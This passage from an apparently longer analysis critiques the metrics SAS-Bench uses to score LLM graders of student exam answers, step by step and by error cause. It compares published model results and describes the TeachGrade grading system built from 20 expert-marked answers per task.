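| Answer | Teacher's cause | Model's cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | A | C |
| 4 | B | A |
| 5 | B | A |
| 6 | C | A |

The model is wrong about every student, so F1 is 0. But the teacher's and the model's labels both include error A three times, B twice and C once, so the correlation between their error counts is 1.

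The two scores can also disagree in the other direction. For example, the teacher and the model may both find errors A, B and C in a single long answer, but in different numbers of steps.

| Cause | Steps, teacher | Steps, model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

The merged lists are identical, so F1 is 1. The rankings are reversed, so the correlation is −1.

The model in the six-answer example would be useless for feedback but gets a perfect ECS, while the model in the long answer at least finds the right kinds of mistake but gets the worst possible score. A low ECS means that the model and the experts disagree about how common the causes are. Neither a low nor a high score shows whether the model put the causes on the right steps. In their main text, Lai and colleagues accurately describe the measure as a test of how well models predict the frequency of different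 causes.

### Wrong totals move errors between bands

Equation 3 of the SAS-Bench paper sorts the experts' errors into bands by the experts' total scores, and the model's errors by the model's own totals. If the two totals for an answer differ, the experts' errors and the model's errors for that answer can end up in different bands.

This can severely lower the score of a model that identifies every cause correctly. Suppose a model agrees with the teacher about the causes at every step of every answer but gives some of the weakest answers middling totals. Those answers contain seven cases of "confused approach" and one formula error.

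| Band and marker | Confused approach | Incorrect formula | Calculation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, teacher | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Low, model | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Medium, teacher | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Medium, model | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The correlation is −0.5 in both bands. Even if the correlation in the high band is 1, ECS is 0. F1 is still 1 because the model named the right causes in every answer.

Something like this probably happened in SAS-Bench. Lai and colleagues plotted the totals from eight of the models and found that they cluster in the middle of the range, because the models gave full marks or zero less often than the experts did. Errors from very poor answers would then tend to move up a band. The paper doesn't give the counts for each band, so it's unclear how much this changed the published scores.

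In an appendix, Lai and colleagues compare ECS across the bands for four models, but they describe sorting the answers by the experts' totals instead. If they sorted the model's errors that way too, a wrong total from the model could not affect the result. They found that ECS tends to fall most in the high band, and concluded that models are better at finding causes in weak answers. That may be right, but strong answers also contain fewer errors, so one or two labels can change the ranking.

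### Short lists and repeated scores

A correlation between two short rankings can take only a few values. Without ties, ρ has 11 possible values for four causes, 21 for five and 36 for six. Ties add some values in between. Swapping two neighbouring causes in a four-cause list lowers ρ by 0.2 and ECS by nearly 7 points, even if the other two bands are unaffected.

The physics multiple-choice results show how coarse the measure can be. Six of the sixteen models have an ECS of exactly 24.18, and three others have exactly 63.92. The six include Qwen3-32B, whose marks agreed well with the experts' (a Collaborative Consistency Score of 85.51), and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, whose marks did not (29.24). The models in each group most likely ranked the causes the same way, or in ways that happen to give the same correlation. A few changes of rank could account for the 40-point gap between the groups.

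The ECS also varies a lot by chance. If a model ranked six causes at random in each band, its ECS would average 0 with a standard deviation of about 26 points. Real models probably favour the same causes in all three bands, which would widen the spread. A model could therefore score 24.18 on one task without any information about which causes are common.

Scores are also noisier for tasks with few answers. Chemistry has only about 17 per band. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, trained graders on three SAS-Bench subjects and had only 25 to 30 test answers for the smallest subject. They pooled all 37 test questions to check whether their improvements were statistically significant.

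The published scores also suggest that the calculation ranked six items for history, although the history list has only five causes. With five items and no ties, each ρ is a multiple of 0.1, and only one of the sixteen history scores fits that. With six items and no ties, each ρ is an odd number of thirty-fifths, so the average over three bands is an odd number of 105ths. Eight of the sixteen scores fit that, including DeepSeek-V3's 58.10, which is 61/105 as a percentage. "Correct step" is the obvious candidate for the sixth item, though it could be something else, such as a category for causes that aren't on the list.

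If the sixth item is "Correct step", it could lower the score a great deal, because a model that follows the prompt would never use that label. Suppose the experts use "Correct step" more than any other label in a band, and the model ranks the five real causes in the same order as they do. Its ρ for that band would be 0.14. This would happen mostly in the high band, where most steps are correct, so it might also explain why ECS falls there.

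In mathematics gap filling, answers get either full marks or zero, so the experts' totals can fill at most two of the three bands. In an empty band, all the experts' counts are zero and the correlation is undefined. Lai and colleagues don't say how they handled this. Three models score exactly 30.00 on the task and DeepSeek-V3 scores 33.33. Correlations of 0.9 and 1, respectively, in one band and zeros in the other two would produce these scores. DeepSeek-V3's low score may therefore reflect a perfect ranking in the only band that contributed to it.

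### Results for the sixteen models

The average ECS over the twelve tasks ranges from −14.34 to 55.90.

| Model | Average | Highest task | Lowest task | Tasks below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.90 | 94.29, mathematics short answer | 15.20, mathematics gap filling | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.00 | 96.58, Chinese gap filling | 7.79, physics short answer | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.53 | 92.31, politics | 10.04, English | 0 |
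| QwQ-32B | 45.90 | 79.05, mathematics short answer | −22.53, English | 1 |
| TinyR1-32B | 44.82 | 82.86, mathematics short answer | −31.52, English | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.02 | 74.32, Chinese short answer | −20.00, English | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.76 | 75.08, Chinese short answer | −4.50, English | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.12 | 82.21, mathematics short answer | −26.99, English | 2 |
| GLM4-9B | 38.43 | 82.40, politics | −25.35, English | 1 |
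| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.26 | 58.81, politics | −15.83, chemistry | 2 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 30.00 | 92.17, Chinese gap filling | −27.10, politics | 2 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 29.30 | 80.38, history | −31.16, English | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.25 | 63.92, physics multiple choice | −27.13, English | 3 |
| Llama3-8B | 14.14 | 61.37, biology | −69.07, politics | 4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | −8.44 | 46.67, mathematics short answer | −80.81, Chinese gap filling | 8 |
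| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | −14.34 | 24.18, physics multiple choice | −45.19, physics short answer | 8 |

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 score highest on ECS, as they do on F1, and the gap between them is too small to mean much. Lai and colleagues note that ECS generally rises with model size. That holds at the extremes of size, but Qwen2.5-14B beats both Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also observe that reasoning models with fewer than 32 billion parameters usually do worse than other models of that size. There are only four such reasoning models, and one is DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which was built for formal proofs.

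The averages are more trustworthy than scores on single tasks, because luck partly cancels out over twelve tasks. Most of the models are clearly better than chance. The two negative averages are close enough to zero that those models may have had no useful information about which causes were common.

On individual tasks, the ranking of the models is sometimes hard to believe. In physics short answer, MiMo-7B-RL (51.05) and Llama3-8B (48.25) score highest, while DeepSeek-V3 scores 7.79. Mixtral scores highest in history, although its history marks agreed poorly with the experts'.

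Of the 192 scores, 36 are negative, and 13 of those are in English gap filling, where the sixteen models average about −15 and the best, DeepSeek-V3, reaches only 24.77. Lai and colleagues suggest that the short and highly variable answers give the models too little information. But a model with too little information should score near zero, above it about as often as below. With thirteen of the sixteen scores negative, it seems more likely that the models share a tendency to choose different labels from the experts. They had the same prompt and probably similar training data, so they could easily all use a specific label where the experts preferred a general one, for example. "Correct step" could have a similar effect, if the calculation included it.

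Llama 3.3 70B's English results resemble the example of the long answer with the reversed counts. The model has the best F1 on the task, 69.64, but an ECS of −12.53. GPT-4o mini's politics results resemble the six-answer example, with an ECS of 92.31 but an F1 of 39.14.

### Summaries for a whole class

ECS is a reasonable measure of whether a model can summarise the mistakes of a large group. A teacher planning a revision lesson might want to know which mistakes were most common among the weakest students, without needing to know who made them or on which line. A summary as accurate as DeepSeek-R1's in mathematics short answer would be useful for this, since its score of 94.29 is what a model would get by swapping only one pair of neighbouring causes in each band.

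For this purpose, it even makes sense to sort the LLM grader's errors by its own totals. A teacher who relies on the grader has only those totals, so the "weakest students" in the summary would be the ones the grader marked lowest. If the grader put the wrong students in that group, the summary would mislead the teacher, and ECS should be lower.

The summary would only rank the mistakes by how common they were, though. A model that found calculation errors in 90% of answers when the true figure was 30% could still have a perfect ECS, and a teacher might spend a week on a problem that most of the class didn't have.

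A model could also get the order right without reading the answers carefully. If calculation errors are the most common mistake in almost any set of mathematics answers, a model that always reports them most often will score well and will give every class much the same summary. Sorting by band guards against this only where weak and strong students make different mistakes. Lai and colleagues found that showing models five marked examples generally raised ECS. The examples may have improved the models' judgement or just shown them which labels the experts tended to use.

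Class size also matters. The mathematics short-answer task has 801 answers, or roughly 267 per band. A class of 30 would have only about ten per band, so one or two wrong labels could change which mistake was most common.

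## Scoring totals and step marks together

F1 and the Errors Consistency Score both compare causes of error. Lai and colleagues designed the Collaborative Consistency Score (CCS) to compare marks. It adds a penalty for disagreement on the step marks to the formula for quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). CCS is the benchmark's only score that falls when a grader gives the right total but puts the marks on the wrong steps.

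### Adding step marks to the kappa formula

CCS keeps QWK's comparison of actual with expected disagreement and replaces the weight:

Wᵢⱼ = α (rᵢ − rⱼ)² / (N − 1)² + ((1 − α) / m) Σₖ (sᵢₖ − sⱼₖ)² / (Nₖ − 1)²

CCS = 1 − (Σ OᵢⱼWᵢⱼ) / (Σ EᵢⱼWᵢⱼ)

The model's total is rᵢ and the experts' total is rⱼ, and sᵢₖ and sⱼₖ are their marks for step k. N is the number of possible totals, Nₖ the number of possible marks for step k, and m the number of steps. The first term of the weight is the QWK penalty, the second is the average penalty over the steps, and α sets the balance between them. When α is 1, CCS equals QWK. Lai and colleagues give 0.5 as an example but don't say whether the published scores use it.

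Suppose an answer has two steps, each worth 0 to 2 marks. The teacher gives 2 and 0, and the model gives 0 and 2. Both totals are 2, so the QWK penalty is 0. The teacher and model differ by 2 marks on each step, the largest possible gap, so the average step penalty is 1. With α at 0.5, the CCS penalty is 0.5.

The three graders of the rectangle question come out like this, if each of the three steps is worth 2 marks:

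| Grader | What went wrong | QWK penalty | Step penalty | CCS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two step marks and their causes | 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| B | Causes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Addition only | 0.028 | 0 | 0.014 |

Grader C has the worst QWK of the three, although its feedback is the best. Grader A ranks last on CCS, and a teacher would probably rank it last too. However, Grader B gets the same CCS as a perfect grader, because CCS ignores causes.

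The step penalty divides each gap by the range of that step and then averages over the steps, so a step worth one mark counts as much as a step worth six. Getting a one-mark step wrong therefore adds 36 times as much to the penalty as being one mark out on a six-mark step. The paper does not explain where each step's range comes from, and the annotations do not include it.

### The 2025 results

DeepSeek-V3 has the highest average CCS, 74.11 out of 100, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 73.76. On QWK, DeepSeek-R1 is first and DeepSeek-V3 second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B is last again, with 21.55. The averages in the table cover all sixteen models.

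| Task | Lowest CCS | Average CCS | Highest CCS | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, short answer | 22.59 | 44.1 | 58.90 | GPT-4o mini |
| Physics, multiple choice | 10.75 | 63.7 | 95.01 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| History, short answer | 2.92 | 55.4 | 80.98 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Geography, short answer | 4.99 | 61.0 | 80.43 | Qwen3-32B |
| Biology, gap filling | 32.19 | 58.5 | 79.12 | DeepSeek-R1 |
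| Chinese, gap filling | 29.85 | 75.7 | 96.00 | QwQ-32B |
| Chinese, short answer | 12.95 | 46.0 | 69.49 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Mathematics, short answer | 0.87 | 41.3 | 58.81 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Mathematics, gap filling | 2.29 | 59.1 | 83.56 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Politics, short answer | 10.44 | 57.6 | 76.75 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| English, gap filling | 22.60 | 47.9 | 73.82 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Chemistry, gap filling | 28.76 | 48.2 | 74.64 | DeepSeek-V3 |

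No model reached 60 on short-answer questions in physics or mathematics, where answers contain long chains of working and students most need to know which line is wrong.

Lai and colleagues found that CCS was generally lower than QWK. The clearest case was TinyR1-32B on mathematics short answers, where CCS was 11.89 points lower. They also found large gaps in history and Chinese short answers, especially among the bigger reasoning models, and took the gaps as a sign that many LLMs still struggle with step marks. But MiMo-7B-RL's CCS was on average 11.47 points higher than its QWK on the two physics tasks and English gap filling.

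Lai and colleagues also cite Llama 3.3 70B as evidence that their measures capture something that totals miss. Of the eight models whose totals they plotted, it had the spread of totals most like the experts'. Yet its average CCS was only 62.73, well behind DeepSeek-V3's, and it trailed on the Errors Consistency Score too. This is weak evidence, because a grader could match the experts' spread exactly and still give the high totals to the wrong students. QWK would reveal that mistake without any step marks.

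### Why CCS can be higher than QWK

Adding a second way to lose points can raise a score because the new weight changes the expected disagreement as well as the actual disagreement.

Suppose an answer has five steps worth 2 marks each, and a harsh grader gives every step one mark too few. The average step penalty is 0.25, and so is the penalty on the total, which is 5 marks too low out of 10. Students' totals usually vary less, relative to their range, than their marks on single steps, because good and bad steps partly cancel out. The expected disagreement on totals is then smaller, so the same penalty lowers QWK more than CCS. A grader that makes small mistakes in the same direction on every step can therefore have a CCS above its QWK. A grader like Grader C, which marks the steps well but gets the total wrong, can too.

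The 2025 paper shows its QWK results only in a chart, so readers can't easily tell how often this happens. Yan and colleagues give both scores for two 2026 models, using the benchmark's direct prompt with no examples.

| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, QWK | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CCS | Qwen3.8-27B, QWK | Qwen3.8-27B, CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, short answer | 62.98 | 52.26 | 63.60 | 45.09 |
| Physics, multiple choice | 82.19 | 86.96 | 84.95 | 82.60 |
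| History, short answer | 89.30 | 80.98 | 91.54 | 83.29 |
| Geography, short answer | 62.55 | 56.15 | 60.75 | 55.72 |
| Biology, gap filling | 89.43 | 72.74 | 91.91 | 75.82 |
| Chinese, gap filling | 90.93 | 86.07 | 98.11 | 93.46 |
| Chinese, short answer | 79.97 | 67.39 | 77.18 | 67.80 |
| Mathematics, short answer | 81.17 | 71.12 | 82.69 | 67.29 |
| Mathematics, gap filling | 37.07 | 37.65 | 88.03 | 88.47 |
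| Politics, short answer | 91.80 | 70.70 | 91.56 | 75.67 |
| English, gap filling | 47.65 | 67.88 | 53.02 | 69.59 |
| Chemistry, gap filling | 87.25 | 66.03 | 92.72 | 80.06 |
| Average | 75.19 | 67.99 | 81.34 | 73.74 |

The general pattern from 2025 still holds. CCS is lower than QWK on nine tasks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and on ten for Qwen3.8-27B. In politics, both models have a QWK above 90, which most researchers would call excellent, but their CCS is 16 to 21 points lower.

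Mathematics gap-filling questions provide a check on CCS. Each answer has only one step, so its total and step mark should be the same, and CCS should equal QWK. The two metrics differ by no more than 0.6 points for either model.

English gap filling is the main exception, with CCS 17 to 20 points higher. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's totals were unreliable there even though it gave the experts' exact mark on 85.5% of the English steps. Addition errors seem the most likely explanation, because the model has to state the total before the step marks and English answers have many steps. A consistent bias across the steps could also contribute.

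Mixing questions worth different numbers of marks may also inflate QWK. Suppose two answers to a 4-mark question earn 0 and 4, and two answers to a 20-mark question earn 0 and 20. Without reading the answers, a grader gives each one half the full mark, which is stated in the prompt. As Yan and colleagues describe the official calculation, it treats all the marks that occur in a task as consecutive levels on one scale. If the levels are based on raw marks, this grader's QWK is 0.25, although a grader with no skill should get 0.

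The gap between QWK and CCS is a reason to look at the step marks, but we can't tell from its size how many of them are wrong.

### Marked examples and scoring guidelines

Lai and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on models and subjects with poor results. One added five answers marked by experts. This raised QWK, CCS and the Errors Consistency Score overall, but on short answers in physics and mathematics, QWK rose and CCS fell. They suggest that the step labels in the examples may have misled the models. These results are also in a chart, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

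Yan and colleagues ran a similar test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with five examples chosen to cover a range of scores.

| Task | QWK, no examples | QWK, five examples | CCS, no examples | CCS, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, short answer | 62.98 | 60.96 | 52.26 | 52.55 |
| Mathematics, short answer | 81.17 | 85.18 | 71.12 | 70.99 |
| Politics, short answer | 91.80 | 84.34 | 70.70 | 78.34 |
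| English, gap filling | 47.65 | 62.83 | 67.88 | 65.68 |

QWK and CCS moved in opposite directions on all four tasks. The CCS changes in physics and mathematics are too small to be meaningful, so the 2026 data don't clearly confirm the drop Lai and colleagues saw. In politics, however, the examples lowered QWK by 7 points and raised CCS by nearly 8, so a team that checked only totals would have discarded them.

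Another experiment by Yan and colleagues bears on whether the step labels misled the models in 2025, although it used their own grading system, which draws on 20 marked answers per task. They rebuilt the system without the step marks and causes in those answers, leaving only the totals. CCS rose from 60.14 to 67.39 in physics and fell from 80.73 to 73.32 in mathematics. The physics result fits the explanation that step labels misled the models, but in mathematics the labels seem to have helped a lot.

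The choice of examples may matter more than the labels on them. For each answer, Yan and colleagues picked five examples with similar wording and a mix of low, middle and high scores. Compared with the prompt without examples, this improved both measures in physics and mathematics, with CCS rising by 6 points and 3 points respectively.

But similar examples don't always help. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that guessed the grade of each example and were then given the correct grade. Choosing examples that resembled the essay being graded didn't improve the grading, and very good or very bad examples often pulled the models' grades towards their own. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

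Examples may mainly teach a grader how harsh to be. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), which also covers essays, giving a single grader twelve examples, two for each score level, raised its QWK by 26.5% but its share of exactly correct scores by only 4.89 percentage points. Much of the QWK gain must have come from essays whose scores moved closer to the human score without matching it. If a grader of exam answers improves in the same way, its totals could become more accurate while it still misjudges individual steps.

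In the other experiment, removing the scoring guidelines lowered most scores. This is less surprising, because a model can't be expected to infer, for instance, whether an examiner gives credit for a correct method after a wrong number. Yan and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they removed the rubric from their system. Across four tasks, average QWK fell from 80.18 to 78.07 and CCS from 75.39 to 74.66, and in mathematics both scores rose slightly. What the system had learned from the marked answers probably made up for much of the loss.

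### One index for two things

The formula for CCS has a more basic problem. In QWK, i and j are marks, and the weight depends only on those two marks, so all the answers in one cell of the matrix O get the same weight.

CCS uses the same matrices, but its weight also depends on step marks, and step marks belong to a particular answer. Here are two answers with the same totals:

| Answer | Teacher's steps | Model's steps | Both totals | Correct penalty |
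|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Both answers go in the cell for "2 from the model, 2 from the teacher", but no single weight is right for both. A formula like this can make a score depend on the order of the answers. For example, a hypothetical program that set the weight from the last answer it read would use 0.5 for both answers in this order and 0 for both in the reverse order.

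One fix is to let i and j stand for answers instead of marks. The actual disagreement is then the average penalty between the model's and the teacher's markings of the same answer. For the expected disagreement, we compare the model's marking of each answer with the teacher's marking of every answer in the task. This works well if all the answers have the same number of steps. But if the model has marked a seven-step answer and the teacher a three-step one, the model's last four step marks have no counterparts. The program could ignore them or treat the missing marks as zeros, and the choice would change the expected disagreement and therefore the score. Such mismatches are common in mathematics, where answers have up to 25 steps.

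The official code has a problem of this kind. Yan and colleagues report that the way it indexes the weights means the order of the answers can change CCS when the number of steps varies. They kept the answers in a fixed order for all their runs. They leave the tests of different orders to a supplementary audit and give no figure for the size of the effect. They also report that, under alternative definitions of the score, the gain from having their system mark each answer a second time was not uniform. So the definition can affect whether a change to a grader looks like an improvement.

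Without a measurement of how much answer order affects CCS, small differences in the score deserve little trust. The 0.35-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 could easily disappear if the answers were in a different order. Reordering is much less likely to explain the 50-point gap between those models and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

Comparing scores from the two papers is riskier, because Yan and colleagues tested fewer answers and may have used a different order. The reported score for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 2026 is about 6 points worse than for DeepSeek-V3 in 2025. More than half of that difference comes from mathematics gap filling, where every answer has one step, so the order shouldn't matter. This task is therefore the safest for comparing CCS between papers, but it is also the one where CCS adds almost nothing to QWK.

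## Wrong step marks that add up to the right total

Experts gave 4 out of 12 marks to a seven-step answer to a mathematics question in SAS-Bench. An LLM tested by Yan and colleagues also gave the answer 4, but two of its step marks were wrong. It gave 2 marks instead of 1 for differentiating a function and 0 instead of 1 for a valid conclusion about an interval, so the mistakes cancelled out in the total. A student who read these marks would think that the valid conclusion was worth no marks.

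Yan and colleagues call this a "cheating-correct" result. They mean that the total is misleading and don't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone. Grader A failed in the same way on the rectangle question, but this case involves a real model grading a benchmark answer.

They tested how well an LLM marks single steps by running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 3,829 SAS-Bench answers, which contain 13,530 steps. Their main measure for steps is step exact match, the share of steps that the model marks the same as the experts. They don't report F1 or the Errors Consistency Score, so the study tests marks and not explanations. A grader like Grader B, which gives every mark correctly for the wrong reasons, would get a perfect score. The study is also not independent of the benchmark, since Yan, Lai and two of their co-authors worked on both.

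### Good totals with poor step marks

With the benchmark's own prompt and no marked examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 75.19 on totals, above the customary threshold of 70 for live use. Its step exact match was only 54.85%, so it gave the wrong mark to almost half of the steps. Exact match falls to about 49% without English, whose gap-filling steps are mostly easy and make up 16% of all steps.

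The last column of the table is the average step error divided by the share of steps the model marked wrongly. It shows how far off the model was, on average, when it made a mistake.

| Task | QWK on totals | Steps with the exact mark (%) | Average step error (marks) | Average error on wrong steps (marks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, short answer | 91.80 | 33.08 | 1.162 | 1.7 |
| Chinese, gap filling | 90.93 | 89.86 | 0.125 | 1.2 |
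| Biology, gap filling | 89.43 | 60.71 | 1.039 | 2.6 |
| History, short answer | 89.30 | 30.28 | 1.858 | 2.7 |
| Chemistry, gap filling | 87.25 | 50.00 | 0.816 | 1.6 |
| Physics, multiple choice | 82.19 | 67.03 | 0.560 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics, short answer | 81.17 | 49.57 | 0.695 | 1.4 |
| Chinese, short answer | 79.97 | 36.13 | 1.561 | 2.4 |
| Physics, short answer | 62.98 | 58.00 | 0.602 | 1.4 |
| Geography, short answer | 62.55 | 44.59 | 0.947 | 1.7 |
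| English, gap filling | 47.65 | 85.50 | 0.155 | 1.1 |
| Mathematics, gap filling | 37.07 | 82.59 | 0.817 | 4.7 |

Politics has the highest QWK of the twelve tasks, but the model gave the right mark to only a third of the steps. History is similar. In English gap filling, the model marked 85.50% of the steps correctly but had the second-lowest QWK. Across the twelve tasks, the Spearman correlation between QWK and step exact match is −0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few tasks. These results give schools no good reason to use QWK to decide which subjects an LLM can safely mark step by step.

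Exact match is a harsh measure when steps carry many marks. If a step is worth 8 marks and the teacher gives it 6, a grader that gives 5 is counted as wrong, just like one that gives 0. On a one-mark step, guessing between 0 and 1 is right half the time. History answers have fewer than two steps on average, so a single step often carries a large part of the marks. Some of the 70% of history steps that the model got wrong must therefore be near misses.

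The average step error counts a near miss as only a small error, but history still has the highest average, at 1.86 marks per step. When the model marked a history step wrongly, it was off by 2.7 marks on average. The annotations don't include the maximum for each step, so this could be a small slip on a ten-mark step or a complete misjudgement of a three-mark one. In mathematics gap filling, where answers earn full marks or none, mistakes were rare but averaged 4.7 marks.

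The English result probably overstates how well the model grades. The model's wrong marks in English were off by about one mark, which suggests that most of the steps are worth about one mark. A grader that gave every such step full marks would be right whenever the student was. Yan and colleagues don't report what that grader would score, so it's hard to say how much of the 85.50% reflects skill.

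### What a second teacher would score

A second expert wouldn't match every step mark either, and nobody has measured how often two experts would agree on these steps. They would probably agree less often on a history step with many possible marks than on a one-mark English step.

LLMs can look much better when the people they are compared with disagree. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 German answers in economics and medicine, which two to five people had rated on a total of 103 criteria. For 91 of the criteria, replacing one of the human raters with an LLM maintained or raised agreement within the group. This test favours the LLMs, because the researchers tried 523 prompt configurations and used the best-performing combination of model and prompt. But the result means that a low match with one set of expert marks isn't enough to show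 that an LLM marks parts of answers worse than another teacher would.

So we can't use the 33.08% in politics to judge how far the model falls short of a human grader, but it shows that a model can reach a QWK of 91.80 while marking about two out of three steps differently from the experts.

### How much of the error cancels

Totals can be more accurate than step marks, either because the errors on the steps cancel, as in the mathematics example, or because the model writes a total that isn't the sum of its step marks.

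DeepSeek-V4-Flash's total differed from the sum of its own step marks in 1,215 answers, or 32%, although it was instructed to add the step marks up. The experts' marks have the same mismatch in 15 answers. The benchmark's output format is a likely cause, since it makes the model write the total before the steps. Yan and colleagues also ran the model in its non-thinking mode, so it couldn't work out the step marks in writing beforehand.

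A program could replace each of the model's totals with the correct sum of the step marks. This would help only if the sum was closer to the experts' total, and Yan and colleagues don't say whether it was. If the model had judged the whole answer well but its steps badly, the replacement would make the total less accurate.

Cancelling is harder to measure because the paper doesn't count the answers with the right total and wrong steps, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Multiplying each task's average step error by the number of steps in a typical answer, and averaging over the twelve tasks, gives about 2.8 marks of step error per answer. The totals were off by only 1.55 marks on average. Some of that difference could come from totals that don't match their steps rather than from cancelling.

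Yan and colleagues also built their own grading system, in which mismatched sums were much rarer, with 277 answers affected and 93% of totals equal to the sum of the step marks. By the same estimate, its step errors came to about 2.1 marks per answer, while its totals were off by 1.25. Roughly two-fifths of the step error therefore does not show up in the totals, and because so few sums were mismatched, most of that gap must come from step errors cancelling out.

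This system also shows that passing the addition check is weak evidence that a grader's step marks are correct. Its marks add up in 93% of answers, yet 37% of its step marks are wrong.

Errors can cancel between whole questions too. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, studied a computer vision exam that 570 students took, with two human graders for every paper. For each run of an LLM grader, they calculated its bias on each question, meaning the average amount by which it marked too high or too low. They then compared the sizes of these biases with the bias on the total:

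Cancellation = Σ|b_q| − |Σb_q|, where b_q is the bias on question q

The largest cancellation was in a run of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which gave 0.89 marks too many on one question and 1.30 and 0.75 too few on the other two. Ignoring sign, these biases add up to 2.94 marks, but the bias on the total is only −1.16. The other 1.78 marks, or 61%, cancel out.

In many other runs, the biases on different questions did not cancel in the total. For example, when Habibullah and colleagues told 17 open models to be harsh graders, every model marked too low on all three questions. Cancellation appeared only in runs whose totals had little bias overall. This is a problem for anyone choosing a grader by its totals, because the graders that look best are the ones whose biases could be cancelling. These figures are averages over all the students, so even in a run that shows no cancellation by this measure,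 errors could still cancel within one student's paper.

### Learning from 20 marked answers

Yan and colleagues built TeachGrade to learn the experts' marking habits without retraining the model. For each task, it uses 20 answers in which the experts have already marked each step. None of the 20 is among the test answers, though they may answer the same questions.

Before any grading starts, an LLM compares answers that earned more credit with answers that earned less and writes rules that would explain the difference. One rule for politics gives about half the credit for a point when the student states the right principle but doesn't apply it well enough to the source material. The system also stores the marked steps as examples, each with a note of how complete it was, based on its mark as a fraction of the highest mark any comparable step earned.

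It then marks each new answer twice:

1. In the first pass, the model marks the answer using the rules. It also describes what the student did in each step and estimates how complete the step is.
2. A search finds up to six stored examples for each step, preferring those with similar wording and a similar level of completeness.
3. In the final pass, the model marks the whole answer again with the rules and the examples, but without seeing its earlier marks.

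The mathematics answer at the start of this section shows why the search uses completeness. The first pass gave the interval conclusion a mark of 0 but also estimated that the step was 100% complete. The search therefore found examples of complete steps, and the final pass awarded the conclusion its mark. All seven step marks from the final pass matched the experts'. With the benchmark's own prompt, the model had given the same answer 2 out of 12 and marked four steps incorrectly.

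| | Benchmark's prompt | First pass | Final pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average QWK | 75.19 | 83.69 | 84.71 |
| Totals exactly right, average over tasks (%) | 37.61 | 43.38 | 45.92 |
| Steps exactly right (%) | 54.85 | 60.09 | 62.71 |
| Average step error (marks) | 0.868 | 0.618 | 0.601 |
| Answers where the total isn't the sum of the steps | 1,215 | 556 | 277 |

Step exact match rose on all twelve tasks. The overall gain of 7.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.95 to 8.79) is unlikely to be due to chance. About two-thirds of it appeared after the first pass. The rules may be the cause, but the first pass also makes the model describe every step, which could help a model that otherwise doesn't reason in writing.

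QWK was a poor guide to these improvements. In politics it barely moved, from 91.80 to 92.24, while step exact match rose from 33.08% to 43.23%. On Chinese short answers, QWK fell by about a point while step exact match rose by nearly 10 points. In English, QWK rose from 47.65 to 72.52, but step exact match rose by just 2 points. This fits the suspicion that addition errors caused the poor English totals, although Yan and colleagues don't break down the mismatched sums by task.

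The final pass helped less than the mathematics example suggests. It moved 1,677 of the first pass's step marks closer to the experts' and 1,426 further away. In biology and physics multiple choice, it made the step marks less accurate. Overall, it raised step exact match by 2.6 points (confidence interval 1.89 to 3.37), but the interval for its effect on QWK, −0.28 to 2.35, includes zero. A team that looked only at QWK might reasonably have dropped the final pass to halve the number of grading calls.

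Yan and colleagues also compared TeachGrade with three other grading systems, but only on total marks. The best of the three, OpenJudge, had an average QWK of 81.21 and beat TeachGrade in politics, 94.28 to 92.24. Since a politics QWK of 91.80 was possible despite wrong step marks, OpenJudge's higher score there is little evidence of how well it would mark the steps.

### Whether the step labels help

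Marking 20 answers step by step takes a teacher much longer than giving each one a total. Yan and colleagues also built a version of TeachGrade from totals alone, which shows whether the extra work helped on four tasks. The Collaborative Consistency Score (CCS) in the table covers both totals and steps.

| Task | QWK, with step labels | QWK, totals only | CCS, with step labels | CCS, totals only |
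|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, short answer | 69.83 | 68.77 | 60.14 | 67.39 |
| Mathematics, short answer | 86.14 | 83.72 | 80.73 | 73.32 |
| Politics, short answer | 92.24 | 93.86 | 86.30 | 85.70 |
| English, gap filling | 72.52 | 55.19 | 74.37 | 72.85 |
| Average | 80.18 | 75.39 | 75.39 | 74.82 |

On average, step labels raised QWK by nearly 5 points but CCS by only half a point, even though CCS is the score that includes the steps. English accounts for about 90% of the QWK gain. The small average change in CCS combines a large gain in mathematics with a large loss in physics.

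The mathematics result makes sense because credit there often depends on whether a later line is still valid after an earlier mistake, and a total doesn't show how the experts handled that. In physics, the system may have had too little to learn from. Its 20 physics answers produced 32 stored examples, compared with 101 in mathematics and 199 in English, so the search had to choose six examples for each step from a very small pool. With only 100 test answers in physics, chance could also explain part of the drop.

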